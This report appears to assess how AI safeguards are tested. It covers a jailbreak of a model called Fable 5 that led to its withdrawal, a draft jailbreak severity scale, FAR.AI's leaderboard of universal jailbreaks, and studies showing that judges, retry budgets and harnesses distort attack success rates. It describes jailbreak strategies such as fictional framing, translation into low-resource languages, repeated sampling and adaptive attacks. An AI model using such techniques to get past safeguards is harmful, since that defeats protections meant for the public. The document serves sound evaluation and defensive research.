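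Attackers can bypass the safeguards of other models as well as those of Fable 5. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes automated tests by Nicola Franco, a researcher at AI4I, using 7,826 harmful requests on many subjects. The most successful attack bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5 on 6.1% of the requests and those of Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, on 11.5%. The government left Opus 4.8 on sale throughout, so its case against Fable 5 had to depend on what an attacker could gain from a bypass.

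### What attackers could already get

The gain from a jailbreak is the difference between what an attacker can do with it and what she could do without it. For a given set of tasks, it can be written as:

**Gain = P(success with the jailbroken model) − P(success with the best available alternative)**

Suppose a jailbroken model finds 90% of the flaws in some simple programs, while a free tool finds 88%. The safeguards have failed, but the attacker has gained only two percentage points. On harder programs, the same model might find 40% and the free tool 5%, a gain of 35 points. Without the free tool's score for comparison, a reader cannot tell whether a jailbreak makes attacks any easier. The answer also depends heavily on the tasks the evaluator chooses.

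Anthropic reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found. It also reported that all eight models it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's findings are correct, the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere.

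But Anthropic was testing its own defence while its most advanced public product was off the market. It did not publish the prompts, the number of tries or the success rates, or explain who judged the results. The statement that a model "could" produce the demonstration is true whether the model succeeds every time or once in 50 tries. Readers also need to know whether the other models had to find the flaw themselves or received hints about where to look. Amazon's report may contain some of this information, because Moussouris says its researchers put the same requests to Opus.

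If Haiku 4.5 can do the task, the task is too easy to reveal what Fable 5 can do that weaker models cannot, even in a perfectly run comparison. A technique that makes Fable 5 find simple flaws might also make it find difficult ones. Sacks's argument depends on this possibility, since he reasoned from the capabilities of the underlying model, while Anthropic reasoned from what the model had produced in Amazon's tests.

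Mowshowitz suggests an experiment that could settle the matter, though nobody has published results from one. Testers would take real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One group would attack the software using Fable 5 and the reported technique, and another would use the weaker models. Neither group would know where the flaw was. If the Fable 5 group did better, the bypass would have given them a capability that the weaker models don't provide. Mowshowitz expects it wouldn't, because the attackers would still have to work out the flaw from the repaired code and build the exploit themselves. The flaws would have to stay secret until someone repaired them, but a government laboratory could run the experiment and publish only the counts.

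News accounts gave Anthropic's comparison more authority than it had. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* stated the results as fact, directly after a sentence about a joint investigation by the company and the government. Resilient Cyber credited the tests to Amazon in its introduction, but correctly named Anthropic further down. It also reported that CAISI had confirmed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which was Anthropic's wording for what CAISI's researchers thought.

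Some accounts exaggerated in the other direction. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article in a newsletter that disclosed a tie to Amazon's board, said the researchers had obtained information about how to conduct a cyberattack. An account that kept to the public evidence could read:

Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities after it had refused a direct request. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says eight other models, including weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Neither company has published its test data, and nobody has published a test of whether the technique works on flaws that other models cannot find.

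### The case for withdrawal

Whether to withdraw the model depends not only on evidence of a real gain but also on how much risk the government accepts, what defenders would lose and whether a smaller remedy would be enough. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be cause for recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly every new release. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

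An official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This makes some sense, since the more dangerous a model is, the fewer gaps in its safeguards a government can tolerate. But Lutnick published no threshold that other developers could check their models against. The conditions for restoring access were also unclear. One source told Axios, in a passage quoted by Willison, that restoring access might depend on an "attitude fix".

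The order also covered Mythos 5, which lacked the classifiers that the researchers had bypassed. As Mowshowitz argues, a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to withdraw a model that never had them. Officials may also have had other reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5's launch. According to the same report, officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it extended access to Mythos to more organisations, including a South Korean telecoms company that they suspected of ties to China. The order is therefore poor evidence that Amazon's finding was serious.

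Mowshowitz calls the government's justification nonsense, but he still thinks Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued its case. That would have set a precedent for when the government has a better reason to ask.

The remedy that ended the suspension was narrow. Anthropic said its new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only that technique, not jailbreaks overall. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which the company says could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, a determined attacker could still get most of what the new classifier blocks, perhaps even from the same product.

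### The draft severity scale

After the restoration, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The aim was to let developers and governments describe jailbreaks in the same terms. The levels run from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four factors:

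| Factor | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Existing tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt |
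| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | It is already public |

The grader adds the four scores to get a provisional level. She can raise it if the total understates the danger, for example when the model reveals an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, but she cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

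Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging tool that many Java applications use. The flaw became public in December 2021. NIST gave it 10 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software flaws (Beraud, 2024).

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model just before Log4Shell was disclosed and got it to find the flaw. The capability gain would have been high because no other tool could have found it. Breadth might have been zero if the technique worked only on this flaw, but the grader could have raised the final level because the flaw was new, critical and in software used by companies everywhere. If someone got the same output from a model today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0, because the baseline now includes scanners, all of which detect Log4Shell.

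A flaw can still be dangerous when the score on this scale is zero. Check Point Research counted 40,000 attempts to exploit Log4Shell in the first 12 hours after disclosure and a total of 830,000 after three days, according to ITPro's *Log4Shell*. The flaw became more dangerous while a model's ability to find it became less valuable to attackers. A report that gives a CJS level should therefore give the assessment date and explain that the level measures what the jailbreak adds.

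### Who sets the baseline

The scale would not have resolved the dispute over Fable 5. A grader who accepted Anthropic's comparison would give Amazon's finding a zero for capability gain and stop there. One who agreed with Sacks that the technique opened the way to Mythos's full capabilities might give it a four. The two sides would have needed the missing experiment to agree on this first score.

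Developers also influence the baseline through the models they sell. Anthropic counted its own Opus 4.8 among the tools that attackers could already use. When a rival releases a model as capable as Fable 5, jailbreaks of Fable 5 will score as less severe, even if its safeguards have not improved. This makes sense as a measure of what one more jailbreak adds, but if every developer can point to the others' models, all of them may report low severity while attackers' tools keep improving. Graders need a dated list of comparison models that no single developer controls, and a rule on whether to count models that also need a jailbreak. In Fable 5's case, Anthropic said other public models could find the flaws without a jailbreak.

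Assessors can disagree even when they use an established scale. Resilient Cyber cites a software flaw that NIST scored at 9.1 out of 10 on CVSS, IBM at 7.7 and the research firm Volerion at 4.4. The CJS scale's ban on lowering a score prevents a developer from playing down a jailbreak after the first assessment, but it does not help if the developer makes that assessment itself and scores too low. A developer has a commercial reason to choose a low score, and officials who have already ordered a suspension have a reason to prefer a high one.

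It is still useful for a developer to grade a jailbreak of its own model, because it can respond fastest. Its grade is more useful if it publishes the score for each factor, the comparison models, the number of tries and the date, and lets an outside grader with access to the same evidence publish a separate score. Researchers who submit jailbreaks through Anthropic's reporting channel could propose their own scores. Outside testing can also supply some of the missing evidence, and FAR.AI later tested Fable 5's safeguards for its ranking.

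## FAR.AI's ranking of model safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tested Claude Fable 5 in the week of 13 July 2026, about two weeks after Anthropic had restored it with a new classifier. Amazon's researchers had worked by hand with one technique, whereas FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks each on Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. It published its ranking of the four models on 29 July as the AI Security Leaderboard. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain, for Grok and Gemini, and none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding none limits how common such jailbreaks can be, but only among attacks of the kind FAR.AI tried. It doesn't prove that the two models are safe, although readers can easily take it that way.

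### How FAR.AI built and scored the attacks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) started with 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example inside a story or an unfinished document. The rest disguise the text, add material such as a false claim of authority, or send a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways.

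A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, with roughly equal numbers for each core strategy. One experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to test them, assembled another 500 from techniques that tend to work in practice.

The test set contains 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Trying every attack on every request would have taken over two million queries, so FAR.AI screened the attacks in stages. An attack first had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24. FAR.AI tried the attacks that passed both stages on all 72 requests, and counted an attack as universal for that model and domain if it succeeded on at least 54 (75%). Elsewhere the paper says "greater than 75%", which would require at least 55 successes.

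The screening rejects few real jailbreaks. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 3% chance of failing the first stage.

FAR.AI accessed all four models through their developers' APIs, with whatever safeguards were running there. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, scored each answer on compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. An answer had to pass on all three.

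### What FAR.AI found

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

These totals count an attack once if it is universal in at least one domain. FAR.AI describes the expert's advantage as roughly tenfold. By hit rate, which adjusts for the smaller expert pool, the advantage was about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini.

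Results differed sharply by domain. No random attack was universal in biology on any of the four models, and the expert's attacks on Grok 4.5 also failed there. One likely reason is that, when FAR.AI sent the requests without any jailbreak, all four developers' APIs rejected at least 80% of the biological ones before the model began to answer. Google's API rejected almost nothing in the other domains, while Anthropic's rejected every request in all five. Fable 5's result may therefore reflect Anthropic's filters more than the model's own training.

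In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, its announcement of the ranking, FAR.AI wrote that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that "pulled harmful information across every domain we tested". But according to the paper, $58 is the average cost of an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and FAR.AI found no universal attack on Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement would therefore mislead a reader who is mainly worried about biological weapons.

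FAR.AI also announced that it had tested the models "under identical conditions", which is nearly true. It tested Gemini two weeks before the other three and limited it to shorter answers. It also screened Fable 5 and Sol at a medium reasoning level, and Grok and Gemini at a high one. The differences in answer length and reasoning level should have made the test harder for Fable 5 and Sol, so they do not explain why those two came out ahead. A longer answer has more room for harmful detail, and more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

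### The price of a jailbreak

The dollar figures were the most quotable part of the leaderboard, and they depend heavily on what FAR.AI imagined the attacker doing. The $58 is an average: spending on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so an appendix to the paper estimates the cost of finding the first:

**Cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried before success × attempts per candidate**

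This method treats near-identical jailbreaks as partly the same discovery, which raises the cost. For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, the announcement gives $24. The appendix gives $206 for an attacker who first screens each candidate on eight requests and $954 for one who tests every candidate in full. None of the three figures is wrong, but a report that prints one should say which attacker it describes. All three apply only to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools.

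For Fable 5 and Sol, FAR.AI could only estimate a lower limit of about $14,200 on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak. It assumed that a search of this size would find about three on average and had found none through bad luck, which would happen about 5% of the time. It then calculated the cost of finding one at that rate. The limit therefore grows with the size of the test. If FAR.AI had run half as many attacks and all had failed, the limit would have been about half as high. The same $14,200 appears for Grok and Gemini in biology.

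FAR.AI says the cost of breaking a model varied "by over a hundredfold", but it is comparing Grok's $58 average with this lower limit, which comes from the other method. If both figures are for the attacker who tests everything in full, the gap is at least 15- to 20-fold in the four domains where Grok failed. Grok is still the cheapest model to break under every setting FAR.AI tried, and Gemini is the second cheapest.

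### What "none found" supports

Suppose that a share *p* of all the attacks FAR.AI's program could assemble are universal against Fable 5. The chance that *n* independent random attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the largest share that is still reasonably consistent with finding nothing:

**p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

For *n* = 1,000, the bound is about 0.3%.

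The right value of *n* is 1,000, the number of attacks, and the 0.3% bound applies to attacks that are universal in at least one domain. One of the paper's charts counts pairs of attacks and domains, so an attack that works in three domains appears three times. Using 5,000 pairs as *n* would give a bound of 0.06%, but this would be wrong because each attack produces five of those results, so they are not independent. FAR.AI spread its random attacks evenly over the 23 core strategies, so the bound gives each strategy equal weight.

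A 0.3% share of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so FAR.AI's result does not rule out a very large number of working jailbreaks that its program could have assembled but did not.

A model with a count of zero may still have given harmful answers. An attack that succeeded on a third of the requests would not appear in the totals. In Nicola Franco's tests, described earlier, the best attack on Fable 5 worked on 6.1% of requests, which is consistent with FAR.AI's zero. Timm and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 and Sol "were robust to all jailbreaks tested", but it would be more exact to say that no attack reached the 75% threshold.

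Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how many clean tests different claims require. One row of her table concerns false certification, in which an unsafe model gets through a test without a single failure. To keep the chance of this below 5%, an evaluator needs:

| True rate of harm | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent tests needed, all clean | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

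Here the "rate of harm" would be the share of random attacks that are universal. FAR.AI's 1,000 attacks are more than enough to rule out a share of 1%, but not 0.1%, because at 0.1% there would still be about a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 was universal.

Kaur still gives clean results weight when the evaluator can show that the same procedure exposes a weak model. FAR.AI has something close to that, since its attacks broke Grok and Gemini. Universal attacks made up 1.8% of the random attacks on Gemini. If Fable 5 were equally vulnerable, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about one in 77 million. The evidence that Fable 5 and Sol resist these attacks better than Gemini and Grok is therefore very strong, but it doesn't establish whether Fable 5 or Sol is more resistant.

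### Attacks outside the pool

The bound covers only attacks that the program could have drawn. For Grok, the random attacks alone would put the share of universal jailbreaks between about 5% and 8%, but the share among the expert's attacks was 77%. The expert used the same techniques but chose the combinations deliberately, and the random sample did not indicate how often that would work.

For the same reason, it would be wrong to add the expert's 500 failed attempts against Fable 5 to the 1,000 random ones and report a bound of 0.2%. One person chose those 500 deliberately, so they are not a random sample. They are still useful evidence, and a report can say that they failed.

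FAR.AI's 1,000 attacks are also limited evidence about new strategies, because they rest on 23 core strategies. Kaur warns that prompts built from a few templates contain less information than their number suggests. Even if the 23 were a random sample of every strategy attackers might use, and all of them had clearly failed, the upper bound on the share of strategies that work would still be 12%.

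FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks, partly because of cost. In these attacks, the attacker reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview, FAR.AI's Adam Gleave says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. The formula is also poorly suited to adaptive attacks. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. With *n* = 1, the upper bound is 95%, so a single failed campaign rules out almost nothing by this method.

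Some evidence suggests that a model's resistance to fixed attacks is a poor predictor of its resistance in longer exchanges. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared the success rates of attacks made in a single message with those made over several. The rates differed by as much as 55 percentage points, for Gemini 3 Pro, and by 35 points in the opposite direction for another model. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, but its general point fits FAR.AI's description of adaptive attacks as particularly effective against the most robust models.

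With these limits, FAR.AI's finding for Fable 5 could read:

> In the week of 13 July 2026 we tried 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks on Claude Fable 5 through Anthropic's API. None worked on 75% or more of our harmful requests in any of five domains. If our scoring was correct, at most about 0.3% of the jailbreaks our program can assemble would reach that threshold (95% confidence). Another 500 jailbreaks chosen by an expert also failed to reach it. We did not test attacks that adapt to the model's answers.

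### How often the judge missed a jailbreak

The condition about scoring matters because the judge missed many jailbreaks. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and rechecked the disagreements. They found that the judge had counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks.

If the judge missed successes evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the jailbreaks, even a perfect attack would score only about 67% and fail to qualify. The misses can't have been entirely even, because FAR.AI found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3. But the threshold was stricter in practice than 75% suggests, and some of the zeros in biology may be too optimistic.

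Timm and colleagues argue that the judge's errors do not affect the comparison, since its error rates were similar across models. But they could compare the rate of missed jailbreaks for only two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. The sample also included 200 answers from older Anthropic and OpenAI models, but the reviewers found no real jailbreaks among them, so the judge's miss rate for those developers is unknown. The judge would have to miss nearly all of their jailbreaks to erase the gap in the ranking, which is unlikely. Other studies have directly measured how much scores change when evaluators use a different judge.

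### A floor or a security rating

In May 2026, two months before the leaderboard, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a donor-funded research group, argued that nobody has a reliable way to measure AI security. In the press release for its paper *No Security Meter for AI*, BIML (2026) advises people to use benchmarks to compare models on specific tasks and "never treat scores as security ratings". Co-author Gary McGraw says the software industry made the same mistake in the 1990s with penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system. He calls such testing a "badness-ometer" because it can show that a system is bad but not that it is secure.

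FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is a set of attacks it thinks every leading model should withstand. It calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", since a model that passes may still be insecure, while one that fails can be broken with methods that competitors already block. Within those limits, the argument is sound. Two developers passed, so the defences exist, and hundreds of jailbreaks are good evidence that Grok and Gemini lacked them.

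The presentation suggests more than a floor. FAR.AI says the leaderboard ranks safeguards "from least to most secure", and the paper shades its cost estimates as weak, moderate or strong. Every result for Fable 5 and Sol is "strong", which many buyers will read as a rating. "No universal jailbreak found" would fit the evidence better. FAR.AI also proposes that governments could require its standard when they buy AI, which is reasonable as one condition among several. An official who treated a pass as sufficient would be making the mistake BIML warns against.

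FAR.AI reports no test of harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would share first place. Anthropic had accepted more refusals of harmless coding requests when it restored Fable 5, and a buyer would want to know how many more the model now refuses. FAR.AI also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or gave an attacker anything new. Its results could therefore help a grader score breadth and ease of use on Anthropic's draft severity scale, but not capability gain.

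### Notice to the developers

Before publication, FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted version of the report so they could correct errors and improve their defences. It also gave the affected developers full transcripts of successful jailbreaks. The public version leaves out operational details, which governments, safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can request.

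FAR.AI does not say how much notice it gave the developers. It tested Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July and published on 29 July, so SpaceXAI had at most a little over two weeks with the final results. The paper includes no reply from any of the four developers and no information on whether any of them asked for corrections or fixed the weaknesses. Readers would have known whether the companies dispute the findings and whether the attacks still work if the paper had included one line for each company, even "no response".

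FAR.AI had also worked with some of the companies it ranked. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, it reported raising over $30 million and said that OpenAI and Google had made fixes after its earlier testing. One of the two was at the top of the leaderboard and the other near the bottom, so the ranking shows no obvious favouritism. But the paper's acknowledgements thank two firms that arranged expert review of the requests and mention no funders, whom readers should not have to look up elsewhere.

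### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan has more commercial ties. Gray Swan (2026) said when it launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 that it pays for its public evaluations itself and keeps full editorial control of the findings. It also carries out private evaluations for AI labs, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA, which has models in the ranking.

Gray Swan evidently did not hide an embarrassing score for its partner NVIDIA, which is evidence of Gray Swan's independence. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst on agent hijacking. Attackers compromised it within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, against 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the 12 benchmarks that Gray Swan and NVIDIA produced jointly cover other areas, such as data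 protection, content safety and bias. Gray Swan's announcement lists the hijacking benchmark separately from these, so the bad score shows little about whether NVIDIA influenced them.

Developers have also helped with Gray Swan's work on hijacking. Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government institutes helped to design a contest in which 464 people launched more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models. Gray Swan says its research with AI labs informed the tracker's hijacking benchmark. A developer that helps to design such attacks may be better prepared for them, though Google, which Dziemian does not name among the partners, still came first.

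In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the nonprofit evaluator Transluce promises to publish each year the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees, and to label any evaluation that a developer paid for. For 2025, it reported that 32% of its revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as donations. Readers would learn more from the same figures for Gray Swan's private work than from the word "independent".

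The tracker and the leaderboard also show why a rank should never appear without the name of the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the two weak models in FAR.AI's jailbreak test, while Gemini 4 Argon led Gray Swan's hijacking test. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, whose security ranking is also called the AI Security Leaderboard, puts Grok 4.7 third, although Grok 4.5 came last in FAR.AI's ranking. These results do not conflict, because the model versions and the tests differ. A reader told only that Grok did badly on "the AI Security Leaderboard" would not know which version or which test was meant.

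## How much scores change with the test harness

The security rankings of Gemini and Grok covered different versions of the models, so they cannot show how much the choice of test changed the results. Measuring this requires keeping the model fixed and changing part of the setup. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, varying the judge, the number of tries, the software around the model or the attacks. Some of these changes moved a score by more than 80 percentage points.

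### The same answers under three judges

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight jailbreaking methods on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time. They report applying all three of their scoring procedures to the same saved answers.

The simplest procedure, keyword matching, counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of typical refusals. The second uses a classifier trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, and counts an answer as a success if its risk score is above 0.5. In the third, the language model Qwen3-30B follows a published marking scheme. It checks whether the answer is a refusal and, if not, rates how specific and convincing it is.

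Across all attacks and models, the average success rate was 68.3% with keyword matching, 20.0% with the classifier and 26.8% with Qwen3-30B. The averages for each model follow from the paper's full results:

| Model | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Llama 2-7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |

The ranking of attacks also depended on the judge. Translating the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, ranked first under keyword matching (96.0%) and the classifier (62.7%), but last under Qwen3-30B (2.7%). Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's answers to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts these answers as successes because they contain no refusal, even though they don't help an attacker.

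Keyword matching was plainly wrong about those answers, but the study doesn't show which of the other two judges was more accurate, because nobody had labelled the answers independently. The classifier gave an attack based on fictional scenarios a score of zero on every model, while Qwen3-30B gave it 37.3% on average. Qwen3-30B gave its highest score to an attack that uses persuasion, but it also wrote the prompts for that attack and may have favoured answers to its own wording.

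Part of the gap may also come from which answers each procedure scored. When an attack produced several answers, keyword matching and Qwen3-30B processed all of them, but the classifier processed only one, which a separate program had picked. An evaluator who names the judge but omits this selection step has only partly described the scoring.

The study is small and was not repeated to measure chance variation. Its percentages are weak evidence about current commercial products, but the same mistake can occur with any model that answers a harmful request without refusing or helping.

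### One try against the best of many

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates are comparable when they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare (conceptual coherence) and the test measures those quantities accurately (measurement validity).

They found that a well-known comparison of two jailbreaking methods on Llama 2 fails the first condition. The researchers who made the comparison reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival. They generated one answer per request for the rival but 392 for their own method, using 49 combinations of sampling settings eight times each, and judged the answer that looked most harmful.

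A worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that method A has a 1% chance of success on each independent try, and method B has a 31% chance. If A gets 392 tries per request and B gets one, their success rates are:

**A: 1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%**

**B: 31%**

If method A gets 392 tries and method B gets one, A scores 98% and B scores 31%, so A looks about three times as effective. A would match B's single-try score after 37 tries. A fair test gives both methods the same number of tries. With one try each, A scores 1% and B scores 31%, and with 392 each, A scores 98% and B scores almost 100%.

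Evaluators can't convert between one-try and many-try success rates using only the average across requests. If every request has a 1% chance per try, 392 tries will succeed on about 98% of requests. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1%, but 392 tries will succeed on only about 50%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they repeated the Llama 2 experiment. As they made the model's answers more random, the one-try rate stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the rate for the best of 49 tries kept rising because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one.

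Repeating an unmodified request many times can succeed nearly as often as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with very random sampling, and got at least one successful answer for 83% of them. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaking methods reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap is approximate, but much of the jailbreak's apparent success may have come from the extra tries. Giving the plain requests as many tries as the jailbreak would show how much.

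Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar check on Llama 2-7B with 50 unmodified requests. None succeeded when tried once. They also tried each request 100 times at the default randomness of a popular program for running open models. At least one try succeeded for 50% of the requests when Qwen3-30B judged the answers, and for all of them when judged by keyword matching. One of the researchers read the answers without a fixed marking scheme and estimated about 42%. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

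A different budget can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for the fictional-scenario attack. But the rewriting attack could generate up to 25 answers per request, while the fictional-scenario attack could generate only one. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each attack five answers, the fictional-scenario attack succeeded 66% of the time and the rewriting attack 16%. They had also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

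Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition, accurate measurement, depends on the requests as well as the judge. The study of 17 jailbreaks counted a jailbreak as successful when a model explained how adult websites charge for subscriptions, which no reasonable reading of a developer's policy would forbid. Only one of the study's ten requests about political activity would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model complied. Yet the study reported success rates of over 80% for these requests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which a reader would naturally have taken as a failure to enforce the policy.

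### Faults between the question and the score

Evaluators often measure a model's cybersecurity knowledge by comparing its answers with a key, which doesn't require a judge to decide what is harmful. Even then, the test harness (the software that sends the questions and reads the answers) can determine the score.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, examined eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions in total, and ran ten models on them. They kept the questions and answer keys fixed while changing such things as the prompt, the length limit and the scoring rule. They found 15 kinds of fault, some of which had enormous effects:

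| Model and benchmark | What changed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 on SecEval | Length limit raised from 5 to 16 tokens (word fragments) | 0.3% before, 81.4% after |
| Gemma-4 on CTI-Bench's task of tracing flaws to their causes | Whether unreadable answers count as wrong | 100% if not, 0.2% if so |
| Primus-Merged on RedSage-Bench | Whether the answer must match the key exactly or only begin with it | 0.3% or 80.0% |

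GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% because every request failed, so the score does not measure its knowledge. Berriche and colleagues used the model through Microsoft's Azure service, which rejected the requests because they set a limit below its minimum of 16 tokens. The scoring program then scored the error messages as answers, and occasionally a letter in one of them matched the key.

Both scores for Gemma-4 are misleading because the program could read only two of the model's 1,000 answers, both of which were correct. With a better method of reading the answers, Gemma-4 scored 70.9%.

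An evaluator would probably notice that something was wrong if a leading model scored 0.3%. Smaller distortions are more common and easier to miss. On one task, switching between prompting styles changed the typical model's score by 7 percentage points, and the largest change was 40 points.

When Berriche and colleagues ran all the benchmarks with one standard set of testing choices, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer-security questions, all four models specialised in cybersecurity fell three to seven places. A security team that chose one of those four for its original rank would have been relying partly on the original scoring software.

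These shifts may be understated. The paper records no change in GPT-5.4's rank on SecEval, although its score rose from 0.3% to 81.4%, which should have lifted it from near the bottom. The researchers had apparently fixed the fault behind the 0.3% score before they calculated the original ranking. However, their standard harness is not a neutral reference. It uses a language model to interpret the answers, and they acknowledge that other defensible choices would give different scores.

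### Instructions, tools and permissions

A harness can also change how well a model does the work. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had four models look for security flaws in a real program whose flaws were not public, so the models could not have memorised them from published reports. Each model first worked with a short prompt. It then worked with a detailed one and a map showing how the program's functions connect and where data flows. The code, the initial screening and the review of the findings stayed the same. The scores give more weight to severe flaws and are averages of two runs:

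| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prompt and map | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 54 | 100.5 | +86% |
| GLM-5.1 | 118 | 160.5 | +36% |
| Composer-2.5 | 258.5 | 309 | +20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 305.5 | 311.5 | +2% |

GPT-5.5's score was 5.7 times Gemma's with the short prompt, but only 3.1 times Gemma's with the richer setup. A government that wants to know how far small downloadable models lag behind the best would get a very different impression depending on which setup was used.

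Galea Curmi and Wilde attribute the pattern to code context helping weaker models more, but the experiment changed the prompt and the context together. They also ran the detailed prompt without the map, and those results point mostly to the prompt. By simple count, GLM-5.1 found 30.5 flaws per run with the short prompt, 71.5 with the detailed prompt, and only 42 when it also had the map. Gemma was the only model that found more with the map than without it. Even the effect of the prompt is uncertain, because GLM-5.1 may have done more work in its runs without the map, which cost about $71 each, compared with $24 for those with it.

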